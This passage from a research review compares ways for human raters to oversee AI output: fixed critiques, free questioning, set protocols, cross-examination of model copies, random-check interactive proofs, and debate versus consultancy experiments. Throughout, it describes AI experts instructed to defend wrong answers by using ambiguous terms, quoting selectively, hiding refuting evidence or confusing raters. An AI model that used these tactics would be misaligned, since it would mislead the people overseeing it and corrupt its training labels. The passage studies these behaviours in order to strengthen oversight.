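Supporters can reply that developers can measure how often a critic misses flaws. Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues both did this by planting flaws and counting how many were found. A developer who finds that critiques often miss invented facts can retrain the critic before raters see its work, and any correction to a critique reaches every rater. In a free-form dialogue, the chance of missing a flaw also depends on each rater's questions, so a developer would have to estimate it from many sessions.

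But planted flaws are an imperfect guide to natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that, before they added a search for better critiques, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs their contractors inserted. A test that used only inserted bugs would have made this critic look better than it was. Reading critiques before use does not fully solve the problem, because an inspector can look up a false claim but has to find a flaw independently to notice that the critique omitted it.

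Longer critiques help to some extent. Saunders and colleagues found that raters listed an average of 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. With CriticGPT, however, longer critiques identified more real bugs but also included more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

Raters who see the same material do not always make the same mistakes. In the fact-checking study, all the raters saw the same quotations, yet voting raised their accuracy by more than nine points. It could not have done so if they had all been wrong about the same sentences. This is another reason to give raters evidence and let them reach their own conclusions, although a quotation that omits the crucial passage could still mislead them all.

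A rater still can't ask about something the written critique leaves out. Ruth can open the article, but the critique was supposed to reduce that work, and on harder tasks she may not know where to look. The developers of these critics recognised this limitation. Saunders and colleagues suggested that dialogue might help raters more, but did not test it. McAleese and colleagues thought that a single critique might be much weaker than a multi-step procedure in which an AI could explain the problem to the rater.

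## The case for questioning by a set protocol

A set protocol fixes some of the rules for questioning but still lets raters ask about something that a critique leaves out. The argument for it is that much of the variation between free sessions does no good. For example, Omar gained nothing by failing to ask whether Summary A was accurate, and a rule could have made him ask.

A protocol can contain one rule or many. Each rule makes part of the session repeatable, but may remove a choice that a skilful rater would have made well.

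### Light rules

The loosest protocol requires one opening question and leaves the rest to the rater. If all raters had been required to begin by asking whether the article supports every claim in Summary A, Omar would probably have seen paragraph nine before he asked about coverage. An auditor could then compare the opening exchange across all sessions. This protocol restricts raters very little, but their sessions can still diverge from the second question on.

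A rule can also require a type of question instead of exact words. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a set-up in which one AI system questions another. In one version, the questioner is instructed to challenge by default and to aim at the single weakest claim. The same rule would stop a human rater from giving a verdict without asking anything, but two raters might disagree about which claim is weakest.

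With a menu, the rater picks from a list of approved questions. Developers can test in advance how often the assistant answers each question correctly. But whoever writes the menu has to anticipate what raters will want to know, which is also the difficulty with a fixed critique. Ruth could not ask what a "feasibility study" is unless that question was on the list.

Some evidence suggests that ready-made choices help non-experts, but it comes from a different task with the roles reversed. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, an assistant asked users who wanted a website to choose between options or rank them, then wrote up their requirements. With GPT-5, the resulting document covered 67.0% of what the user wanted, compared with 50.3% after a free-form conversation. The closed questions seem to account for only part of this gain. In a test on the site's core functions, they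 added 4.7 percentage points, and letting the system revise later questions based on earlier answers added another 11.7. A fixed menu would lose that second gain. A language model also played the user in nearly all of these tests, and the one human user worked through only ten cases. When Recchia and colleagues gave people AI-written lists of questions to research, their accuracy did not improve.

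A cap on turns makes raters' effort more comparable and keeps transcripts short enough to audit. Experiments on consultancy, in which one AI expert argues for an assigned answer and a judge questions it, often use a cap. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, limited the judge to a set number of rounds of questioning. But a cap may stop a rater who is about to find the problem. With a limit of one question, Lena would have left with the assistant's false answer about the night bus.

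Raters can also record a judgment before they get any help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people choose an answer and state their confidence before AI experts tried to persuade them. The team could therefore measure a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who saw two experts debate, and no gain from consultancy. An initial judgment gives an auditor a baseline for measuring what the assistant changed, though it does not make the conversation more repeatable. Recording it takes extra time, and people who have committed to an answer may look for reasons to keep it.

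### Putting the question to a fresh copy

For important questions, a protocol can require raters to reset the dialogue and ask again, as some of Bowman and colleagues' participants chose to do, and specify how to proceed if the answers differ.

Cross-examination, a related method, comes from research on debate. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which an honest debater and a dishonest one, who defended a wrong answer, argued about physics puzzles before a judge. The dishonest debater often escaped refutation by using ambiguous words.

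In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the tub would overflow only if the total displacement rose, and it does not. The debater could use the first meaning to defend the claim about displacement and the second to defend the claim about the overflow.

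Barnes and colleagues' solution was to save a copy of each debater each time it made a statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what the statement meant. Since the copy did not know which part of the argument was under attack, it could not pick the convenient meaning. If it answered consistently, the opponent could attack whichever step that meaning made false. If it gave conflicting answers, the opponent could show them to the judge.

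Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had to devise substitutes, such as a partner who waits outside the room. To question a copy of a language model from an earlier point in the conversation, the software only has to send the question without the later messages. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a version that removes all the earlier messages of the debate. How much the copy should see depends on what the rater wants to know. Suppose the assistant tells Lena that the council approved "the night bus plan". She needs a copy that has just written those words if she wants to find out whether "plan" means the bus or the study. To check whether the assistant would make the claim again, she needs one that has seen only the article.

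If the protocol requires asking ten fresh copies of the assistant the same question, the record shows how often the assistant gives each answer, rather than a single reply that depended on one conversation. Barnes and colleagues let debaters ask a question roughly ten times and show the judge whichever answer they liked, which is tolerable when an opponent can respond. A rater working alone has no opponent, so a labeling protocol should keep every answer.

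These repetitions take time, and they do not expose a misconception that the assistant repeats consistently, like the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found. A copy may also evade the question, for example by objecting to how the rater framed it. Barnes and colleagues reply that a debater who will not commit to a claim should not be able to rely on it later. A protocol could likewise require raters to disregard any claim that the assistant refuses to confirm.

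### Giving the questioning to an AI

Under a stricter protocol, an AI system questions the assistant, and every rater judges the same transcript. Developers can save the questioner's instructions and run the questioner hundreds of times on one item to see how much the transcripts vary, which would be impractical with human raters.

The transcript then works much like a fixed critique in the form of a conversation. Unlike an ordinary critique, it shows raters how the assistant responded to a challenge. But it still has the main drawbacks of a fixed critique, because raters can't ask follow-up questions and its omissions affect every rater.

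### Random checks, step by step

Under the rules described so far, a developer can measure the labels' accuracy only by testing them on items with known answers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out a protocol whose design limits the chance of accepting a false claim. The protocol draws on the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak checker tests the claims of a powerful prover that may be lying. Here the AI is the prover and a person is the checker. In the main example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule that an AI has written.

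1. **Claim.** The AI claims that the schedule has no conflicts. This must be definitely true or false, and neither the schedule nor the records behind it may change during the review. If the AI revises the schedule, a new review begins.
2. **Check.** Beforehand, the organiser lists every requirement, for example that Lee's two sessions do not overlap. In each round the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Questions that only ask for clarification use up a round but don't count as evidence.
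3. **Evidence.** A running score starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/p, where p is the highest probability with which a false claim could pass that check. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerable risk of accepting a false claim.
4. **Rejection.** One failed check ends the review, and the organiser rejects the claim. The organiser also rejects it if the rounds run out before the score reaches the threshold, although in that case nobody has shown that the claim is false.

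Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time, and the organiser tolerates a 5% risk. The score must then reach 1/0.05 = 20. It starts at 1 and doubles with each passed check, reaching 16 after four and 32 after five, so the organiser accepts after the fifth.

The first guarantee is that the protocol accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the AI adapts its answers. In this example, the score for a false claim has at most a 50% chance of doubling in any round and otherwise falls to zero, so it cannot rise on average. Because the score also starts at 1 and never falls below zero, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

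The second guarantee protects true claims. In each round, the AI must give an adequate answer, with probability at least a, and the person must carry out the check correctly, with probability at least c. If these probabilities are the same in each of n rounds, the two limits are:

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ pⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

Both limits fall as n grows, so each extra check adds protection against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. With five checks that each catch a false claim half the time, the first limit is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If each check on a true claim succeeds 95% of the time, the second is 0.95⁵, so on average only 77% of true claims are guaranteed to pass.

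The 3.1% chance of accepting a false claim after five checks assumes that raters never pass a check that should fail. Zhang and colleagues allow for such mistakes with the formula p = 1 − c(1 − q), where p is the chance that a false claim passes a check, c is the chance that the rater carries out the check correctly, and q is the chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. If raters carry out 95% of checks correctly, p rises from 0.5 to 0.525, and the 3.1% rises to 4.0%.

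### Letting the questions follow the conversation

A rater who draws every question at random cannot follow up on an answer that looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the rater mix random checks with other questions. Before each round, the rater fixes the probability of using a random check. If the round doesn't use one, the rater asks whatever the conversation suggests. The AI must not be able to tell which kind of question it is answering, or it might answer only the random ones carefully.

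The guarantee excludes the rater's own questions because nobody knows how often they would catch errors. If the rater uses a random check in half the rounds, and it catches a false claim half the time, each round has a guaranteed chance of only 25% of catching one. The chance that a false claim passes ten rounds is then at most 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so the rater needs an eleventh round to get below 5%.

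| How often the rater uses a random check | Rater's mistakes on false claims | Rounds needed | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | None | 5 | 3.1% | 77% |
| Every round | 5% of checks | 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| Half the rounds | None | 11 | 4.2% | 57% |
| Half the rounds | 5% of checks | 12 | 3.9% | 54% |

All four rows apply the paper's formulas with a 5% limit on accepting false claims and a 95% success rate for each check on a true claim. Letting the rater follow the conversation more than doubles the number of rounds and guarantees acceptance for only slightly more than half of true claims. The rater's own questions may catch many errors in practice, but a developer would have to establish how many before claiming credit for them.

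Zhang and colleagues describe a test for checking an AI's claim that multiplying two large grids of numbers gives a third. The checker multiplies the grids by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results, which avoids repeating the whole calculation. If even one entry in the third grid is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. With the reliability that the paper assumes for the AI and the person, five checks keep the risk of accepting a wrong grid to 3.3% and accept at least 91.1% of correct ones. Four checks would leave a 6.5% risk, and six would push the acceptance of correct grids below the 90% target.

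Repeating the whole calculation would be an exact test if the person made no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues assume a 6.2% risk that the person would get it wrong, which makes five easier checks safer. But if the full calculation were half as hard as assumed, its risk would fall to 3.4% and it would meet both targets. The advantage of small checks depends on how hard people find each task, which the study did not measure.

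### Where the guarantee stops

Random checks are less likely to catch most errors than to catch a wrong grid of numbers. A ten-session schedule produces a list of 100 requirements, and if only one fails, a random draw has a 1% chance of picking it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need 332 passed checks to bring the risk of missing the failure below 5%. If only a fifth of the rounds use random draws, the number rises to 1,663. Checking every requirement on the list once would be much quicker.

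The same applies to Summary A. If it makes ten claims and only the one about the night bus is false, a rater who draws claims at random needs 29 passes to meet the 5% limit, even if they make no mistakes. A sensible protocol would have the rater check all ten. Random checks are most useful when the work is too long to check completely and any error would show up in a large share of the checks.

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update*, a later account of the OpenAI project, that dishonest debaters could often build long arguments with only one or two flaws, which even an expert opponent could not locate. Almost any step that a judge examined would be sound. Cross-examination does not solve this problem, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges, because an opponent who doesn't know where the flaw is can only guess which step to challenge.

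Many labels also cannot be checked by a method with a known error rate. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgments because these lack a definite truth value, which rules out many of the comparisons that developers use in RLHF. A protocol could establish that the council approved only a study, but not whether Omar is wrong to think the error minor. At most, it could make sure that he knows about the error before judging how serious it is.

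Even for factual claims, someone has to justify the figure for raters' reliability. A trial average would not be enough, because the guarantee needs a minimum reliability that holds at every point in the conversation and against any strategy the AI might use. For example, an AI could answer truthfully but arrange the evidence so confusingly that raters make more mistakes.

The paper's simulations cannot supply this figure, because language models played both parts. They do not test the guarantees either, because they used the set-up from *Trust but Verify*, in which the questioner chooses its own challenges and decides when to accept. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a set of very hard science questions. The answers that Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer,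 Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of cases, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model.

On the even harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's false first answers unchanged, but only 25.0% of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood. Miyake and Norman's novices had a similar problem with the hard manual. These results are a reason to be cautious about having an AI question another that knows more than it does.

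The guarantee also does not establish that a conversation is necessary. A person can run the random test on a finished grid of numbers without asking the AI anything, and could likewise check a summary against an indexed set of quotations. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether dialogue adds anything to such fixed evidence. They propose a trial in which some people get all the evidence at once, others request it piece by piece, and both groups have the same total time.

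### Copying a good questioner

When nobody can divide a judgment into checks beforehand, a developer might instead study the best questioners and turn their method into a protocol. Recchia and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn such a method from examples. They had 192 people question GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with a £6 bonus for anyone whose strategy raised accuracy by at least ten percentage points when an AI imitated it.

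For each participant, the team showed GPT-3.5 a new question and one of that person's dialogues on the same topic. They told the model to imitate the person's strategy and continue a new chat log until it reached an answer, so the model wrote both the questions and the replies. GPT-3.5 scored 75% on the 72 new questions without the dialogues, so a participant's dialogues had to raise its score to 85%. None did, though the best reached 84.9%.

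That near miss is weak evidence of a superior method, because the best of 192 results is usually partly due to luck. The participant who produced it had also held unusually long conversations, and Recchia and colleagues think that imitating them simply gave the model more steps to reconsider its first answer. Asking a model to reason step by step can have the same effect without skilful questioning.

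The test does not show that good questioning is impossible to write down. A dialogue records what someone asked about one problem but not why they asked it, and nobody turned these dialogues into explicit rules. GPT-3.5 also answered its own questions, so it had no independent source to check the replies against. The test also didn't have a second person try to use the method. All the participants had received the strategies from Bowman and colleagues' experiment as written advice, but no group worked without it, so the study cannot show whether the advice helped.

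Recchia and colleagues later tried a stronger model and a different kind of example. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how two especially accurate people had researched questions online. The trained model then wrote imitation records for 362 new questions, and GPT-4o used these to choose answers. It did no better than when asked the questions directly. The people in the original records had found real sources, whereas the model only simulated the research.

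Both attempts copied how people gathered information, which is only part of judging it. In the session about leadership styles, the participant asked good questions and drew out a contradiction, but still chose the wrong answer. A useful written method would also need a rule for what a rater should conclude when two answers conflict.

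## Does questioning the assistant make labels more accurate?

A direct test would give one group of raters a fixed critique, let another group question the assistant that wrote it, and compare both groups' labels with the truth. The closest experiment, from the winter of 2023–24, is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where Khan, Hughes and colleagues studied whether people can get the truth from AI experts who know more than they do. They mainly compared two opposing experts with one, but they also varied whether the judges could ask questions.

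### The closest direct test

The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The experts, copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, could read the whole story. Sessions were either debates between two experts or consultancies with a single expert, whose assigned answer was wrong about half the time. Experts could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. Sessions ran for three rounds with a limit of 900 words, so judges saw similar amounts of text in each format.

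The team recruited and trained 30 people, then kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. In the final test, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions without feedback. Each format had a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which the judge could question the experts between rounds.

| Format | Who challenged the expert | Could the human judge ask questions? |
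|---|---|---|
| Static debate | The opposing expert | No |
| Interactive debate | The opposing expert and the human judge | Yes |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo, asking questions in the judge's place | No |
| Interactive consultancy | The human judge | Yes |

Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debate, at about 88%. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let a judge steer the experts towards whatever is still in doubt. Consultancy judges were right about 78% of the time, again with no significant difference between the two versions. People who saw no transcript scored 60%. With roughly 240 judgments in each of the four formats, the study could have missed a real difference of five or six points between static and interactive debate.

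The result has limited bearing on ordinary fixed critiques because they go unchallenged, whereas someone challenged the expert in every format studied. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions. Comparing it with interactive consultancy therefore shows that people's questions worked about as well as an AI's, but not what would have happened without any questions. In static debate, nobody asked questions, but the opposing expert had a strong incentive to point out false claims.

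The experiment therefore suggests that a rater's own questions add little accuracy once someone else has tested the expert's claims. That is encouraging for protocols in which an AI questions the assistant and every rater reads the same transcript. The experiment does not show whether questioning would produce more accurate labels than an unchallenged critique.

Khan and colleagues also tried AI judges on a larger set of 400 questions. When GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters, the AI judges became less accurate than they were with static debates. In consultancy, however, they became more accurate as the number of rounds increased, up to a maximum of six. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive as the questioning went on, but the dishonest ones' persuasiveness fell more. The team guesses that asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree with whatever the consultant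 claimed.

This is some of the better evidence that persistent questioning can help judges when the expert is one-sided. But each extra round also added another statement from the consultant, which may have helped by itself, and no human judge in the final test had more than three rounds.

### Evidence that judges could not extract

To find out why judges failed, Khan and colleagues read every transcript that led to a wrong answer. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge did not get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In only 14% of them did the judge go along with a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

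The dishonest consultants quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but often did not get it, and then could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or honestly had none. The 74% covers both versions of consultancy, so in some of these cases GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions and failed to draw out the evidence, and the human judge could not ask.

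Suppose Lena could not open the article about the council meeting, and the assistant had been instructed to defend Summary A. It could quote a councillor praising night buses and, if she asked whether anything in the article counted against the summary, falsely say no. She would choose the wrong summary even though every quotation matched the article.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier, similar experiment with people as the experts. Nineteen participants at New York University, most of them from its debate team, took turns as experts and judges. Judges could ask what they liked and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. The consultancies were therefore closer to free-form dialogue than those of Khan and colleagues, which had three fixed rounds.

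Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human expert. When the human consultant defended the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Consultants revealed more of the story than was revealed in debates, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5%, but they alone chose which parts.

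Judges' confidence made these mistakes worse. Each judge scored log₂(p), where p was the probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped at once and gave both answers 50% would score −1. Judges questioning human consultants chose the correct answer 74% of the time but averaged −1.24. Without the penalty for extra rounds, they would have averaged about the same as a judge who always gave both answers 50%. The rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For example, a judge who gave the correct answer a probability of 5% would lose more than four points. A developer who gives confident labels more weight in training would amplify these mistakes.

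GPT-4 was much less convincing than the students when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, and 74% of the time when it defended the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that clumsy lies gave the model away, whereas judges who caught no lie could never be sure the consultant was honest. Careful questioning sometimes got the right passage out of dishonest human consultants too. The team expected this to become harder with more evidence and with experts who were better at hiding it.

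### Questioning a model that is usually right

Consultancy is a worst case, because the expert defends a wrong answer half the time. An assistant in ordinary use is right much more often, and a rater who knows this has good reason to accept its answer. Recchia and colleagues examined that situation in the first of their two studies, which also supplied the dialogues for GPT-3.5 to imitate.

Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions. They made a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and answered again. The team had tested the model on the questions beforehand and chosen them so that it got exactly three of each participant's four right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct.

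Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so they learned something from the conversations. But the model's direct answers were 75% accurate, so someone who accepted all of them would have beaten the average participant. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but they must have missed about 100 of the 576 that it had got right, which accounts for the four-point difference.

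Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant was right and the model's initial answer had been wrong:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or did both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer this time and did not clearly contradict itself later | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
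| The participant apparently meant to choose the other answer | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer or looked it up elsewhere | 2 |

The 40 conversations in the top row are real successes for questioning and cover about one in five of the model's mistakes. In the next 20, simply asking the model again might have been enough. The team also warns that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was good at deceiving people.

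Before their conversation, half the participants read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer. These participants finished at 73% accuracy and the others at 69%, but the arguments did not significantly increase the improvement from first guess to final answer. Participants who had read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate on questions where its initial answer was wrong. The team had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating.

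The arguments also made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities people state and what turns out to be true, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues explain that people who had not read the arguments trusted the model more, and their trust was usually justified because the model was right three times out of four. With a less reliable model, the arguments could improve the score instead.

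All the participants could question the model, so the study cannot show how they would have done by only reading its answer. The team's reanalysis of Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment provides suggestive evidence. Assisted participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly if the conversation went beyond one turn, and a replication showed the same pattern.

Recchia and colleagues infer that some of the original success may have come from raters following a simple rule of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the assistant's. The pattern weakens the case that skilful cross-examination produced the gain. It does not show that follow-up questions did any harm, because difficult questions probably also led to longer conversations.

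### A chat window or a dashboard

The loan experiment by He and colleagues came closer to comparing a conversation with other ways of presenting the same material. Its 306 participants judged ten applications with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They decided on each one alone, then saw the advice and could change their decision. One group saw only the advice. The others could also look up explanations, such as which facts about the applicant mattered most or what change would have reversed the prediction.

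Some participants viewed these explanations in a tabbed dashboard. Others used a chat window, where they either chose from set options or typed questions to GPT-4. Another group used a chat that referred them back to the facts they had relied on in their first decision, and this group's results were close to those of the group using the ordinary chat with set options.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Chat with set options | Chat run by GPT-4 |
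|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| How often people kept a correct first decision when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time taken | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |

The differences in accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance, but the differences in time were significant. People who could type their own questions took almost twice as long as dashboard users, with no measurable gain in accuracy. They were also significantly more likely to abandon a correct decision. Overall accuracy barely changed because the AI was usually right, so deferring to it often led to the correct answer.

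He and colleagues think that the explanations made people feel they understood the AI better than they did, and that GPT-4's fluent replies strengthened this feeling. Consistent with this, when participants named the facts that had most influenced their decisions, the GPT-4 group's lists matched how the AI weighted the facts less well than the lists from the other groups that received explanations.

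Dashboard users chose which explanations to open, so the study compares two ways of exploring the same material, not dialogue with a fixed critique. The team added the GPT-4 group after registering its plan for the other groups. The explanations described how the AI reached its advice, but an accurate account of how a model made a prediction may not reveal that the prediction is wrong. A rater who asks an assistant to justify its verdict on a summary may have the same problem.

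### Another question or another side

Two later studies of debate help to separate the value of asking questions from the value of hearing an opposing view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o, which cited sources and acted as either one adviser or two opposing ones. Accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser, which was wrong about half the time, and from 63.2% to 70.1% with two. People could ask questions in both formats, so the opportunity to ask cannot explain the gain.

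After questioning a single adviser, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser was wrong. So judges resisted wrong advisers only some of the time, and the gain and the loss almost cancelled out.

An adviser who was right more often would help on average. If these rates held for one who was right 90% of the time, judges would be correct in about 79% of cases:

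(0.9 × 84) + (0.1 × 37) ≈ 79

That is far better than judging alone, but worse than accepting every answer the adviser gives, which would give 90%. The calculation is only rough, because people would probably trust a more reliable adviser more. Recchia and colleagues' participants were also less accurate than their model, though by a smaller margin. A study that compares assisted raters only with unassisted ones can therefore make questioning look useful even when the assistant alone would have produced better labels.

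Carro and colleagues tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. It played a one-sided consultant, which 80 people questioned about scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. About as many people switched from a right answer to a wrong one as the other way round. The 92 people who read a finished debate transcript could not ask questions, but their accuracy rose to 58%. Their confidence rose by less, from 58% to 68%.

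Only the readers improved, but the two groups started from different levels, and their final scores are too close for samples of this size to show that either format leads to more accurate answers. The debates also differed from the consultancies in two ways at once, since they presented both sides and left out the judge's questions. Even so, the readers' gain shows that people can correct their beliefs without asking questions when the text seriously challenges each side.

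Tests with AI judges suggest that the challenge can be short. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI judges decide whether a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems were correct. Letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect in preliminary tests, so they left it out of the main experiment. In that experiment, a single critique by a separate copy of the stronger model produced nearly all the benefit of a full debate.

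The critiques improved judgments in three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tried. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critique. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critique, but in only 16–31% with one. People may behave differently, since Carro and colleagues found that human judges gained from debate in ways that AI judges mostly did not. But a rater can still accept a critique or an assistant's reply without checking it, so the finding is a warning about both formats.

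### When questions help

Questions help most when the rater can check the reply against something other than the assistant. If Lena asks where the article mentions the night bus, she can read the paragraph the assistant cites, but if she asks whether the assistant is sure, she has only its own account of its confidence. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their protocol, which does not count clarifying questions as evidence.

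Khan and colleagues' tests support this emphasis on checkable replies. In both debate and consultancy, AI judges were most accurate when the experts could only quote the story and least accurate when they could only argue. In a survey during the trial stage, 13 of 16 human judges reported relying mostly on quotations. Jain and colleagues also found that quotations helped raters more than the AI's reasoning and verdict did.

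Unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, raters of a summary can usually open the source, so it would be hard for an assistant to hide one paragraph of a ten-paragraph article from them. With a long report or a large body of software, a rater who has access to everything may still depend on the assistant to find the relevant part, and the assistant's choice of evidence then matters almost as much as it did in consultancy.

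Access to sources is not enough either. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes per question checking GPT-4's answers online. They scored 73–74%, again close to the model's 75%, and checking made them more confident in its answers even when those were wrong. These participants could not question the model, but the result shows how easily people can still believe a mistake after looking for evidence.

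The assistant must also be willing to produce evidence against its own view. Asking an honest assistant for contrary passages has a good chance of finding them if they exist. A reply that there are none is therefore some evidence that none exist, but only if the assistant is honest, and the rater may not be able to tell that from the conversation. Developers could measure this willingness beforehand by asking the assistant for evidence against its verdicts on items with known flaws and counting how often it supplies the decisive passage. An honest assistant can still be mistaken, but it is then more likely than a dishonest one to contradict itself or cite a passage that does not support its claim.

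Finally, the rater has to know what to ask. Omar had the article and a truthful assistant, but he asked only about coverage. Recruiting people who will ask better questions may be difficult. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, accuracy correlated only weakly with numeracy (r = 0.25) and with skill at judging logical arguments (r = 0.15), and neither reliably predicted the results in further analyses. Half the participants knew about the £6 bonus for a strategy that helped an AI, and they were no more accurate than the rest.

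## Do labels from dialogue vary more, and what does the variation cost in training?

Average accuracy doesn't show how much raters differ from one another or how often they make the same mistakes. Dialogue probably leads raters to make more varied mistakes, so combining several labels removes more of the error, while a fixed critique leads more of them to make the same mistakes. No study has measured this directly, so the evidence comes from debate experiments, survey interviews and annotation projects.

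### Where the variation comes from

Some raters are better than others at questioning an assistant. Ruth asked whether the article supported every claim in Summary A, while Omar asked only about coverage. If these are their habits, Omar will keep missing invented facts, and collecting more labels from Omar won't correct this error.

Raters who ask the same questions in a different order may also get different replies, because an early mistake by the assistant can carry over into its later answers. Raters also stop at different points. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds partly because judges in an earlier experiment had sometimes stopped too soon. Even if two raters ask the same questions in the same order, the assistant's replies can differ by chance.

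Raters also change over time. They may improve with practice, as Google DeepMind's fact-checkers did, or grow tired. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful work, such as reading about violence or self-harm, may gradually change which answers raters prefer. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, since most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not people who compare AI answers. These changes could affect either format, though longer sessions may tire raters sooner.

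A fixed critique removes the variation caused by raters asking different questions and stopping at different points. But if the critique that the developer saves happens to omit the night bus, the omission affects every rater's label instead of just the label from one conversation.

### How much judges differed in debate and consultancy

Khan and colleagues measured the accuracy of each of their 21 judges. Accuracy varied more between judges in consultancies than in debates, and the extra variation came from consultancies in which the consultant defended the wrong answer. When the consultant defended the right answer, accuracy varied about as little as in debates. This suggests that a rater's skill matters most when the AI is misleading.

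Some of the spread must be luck. Each judge made about 45 judgments, and a consultant defended the wrong answer in only about 11 of them. Two equally skilled judges could easily differ by two or three correct answers out of 11.

The team found no significant difference in variation between the static and interactive formats. This is weak evidence against the worry that questioning makes labels erratic. Each judge made only about 11 judgments in each of the four formats, so the study could have detected only a large difference. The three-round limit also removed most of the variation in when judges stopped. The team selected the judges partly for agreeing with one another, so developers who hire raters without this filter should expect more variation.

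Voting shows how much the judges' mistakes overlapped. Between four and eight judges answered each question in each format. When the team combined their votes, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to 95–98%. If five judges were each right 88% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 98.6% of the time. Most of the mistakes in debates must therefore have been particular to individual judges, although with 47 questions, each question is worth about two percentage points. Khan and colleagues leave open whether voting mainly corrected judges' lapses or made up for weak arguments by the honest debater.

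Voting also helped human judges in consultancies, but not an AI judge. Taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised accuracy by four points in debates but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancies. Voting makes a judge less accurate on any question it gets wrong more than half the time, and a model that sides with a dishonest consultant once will probably do so again, while different people are less likely to fall for the same argument.

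### Same words or same meaning

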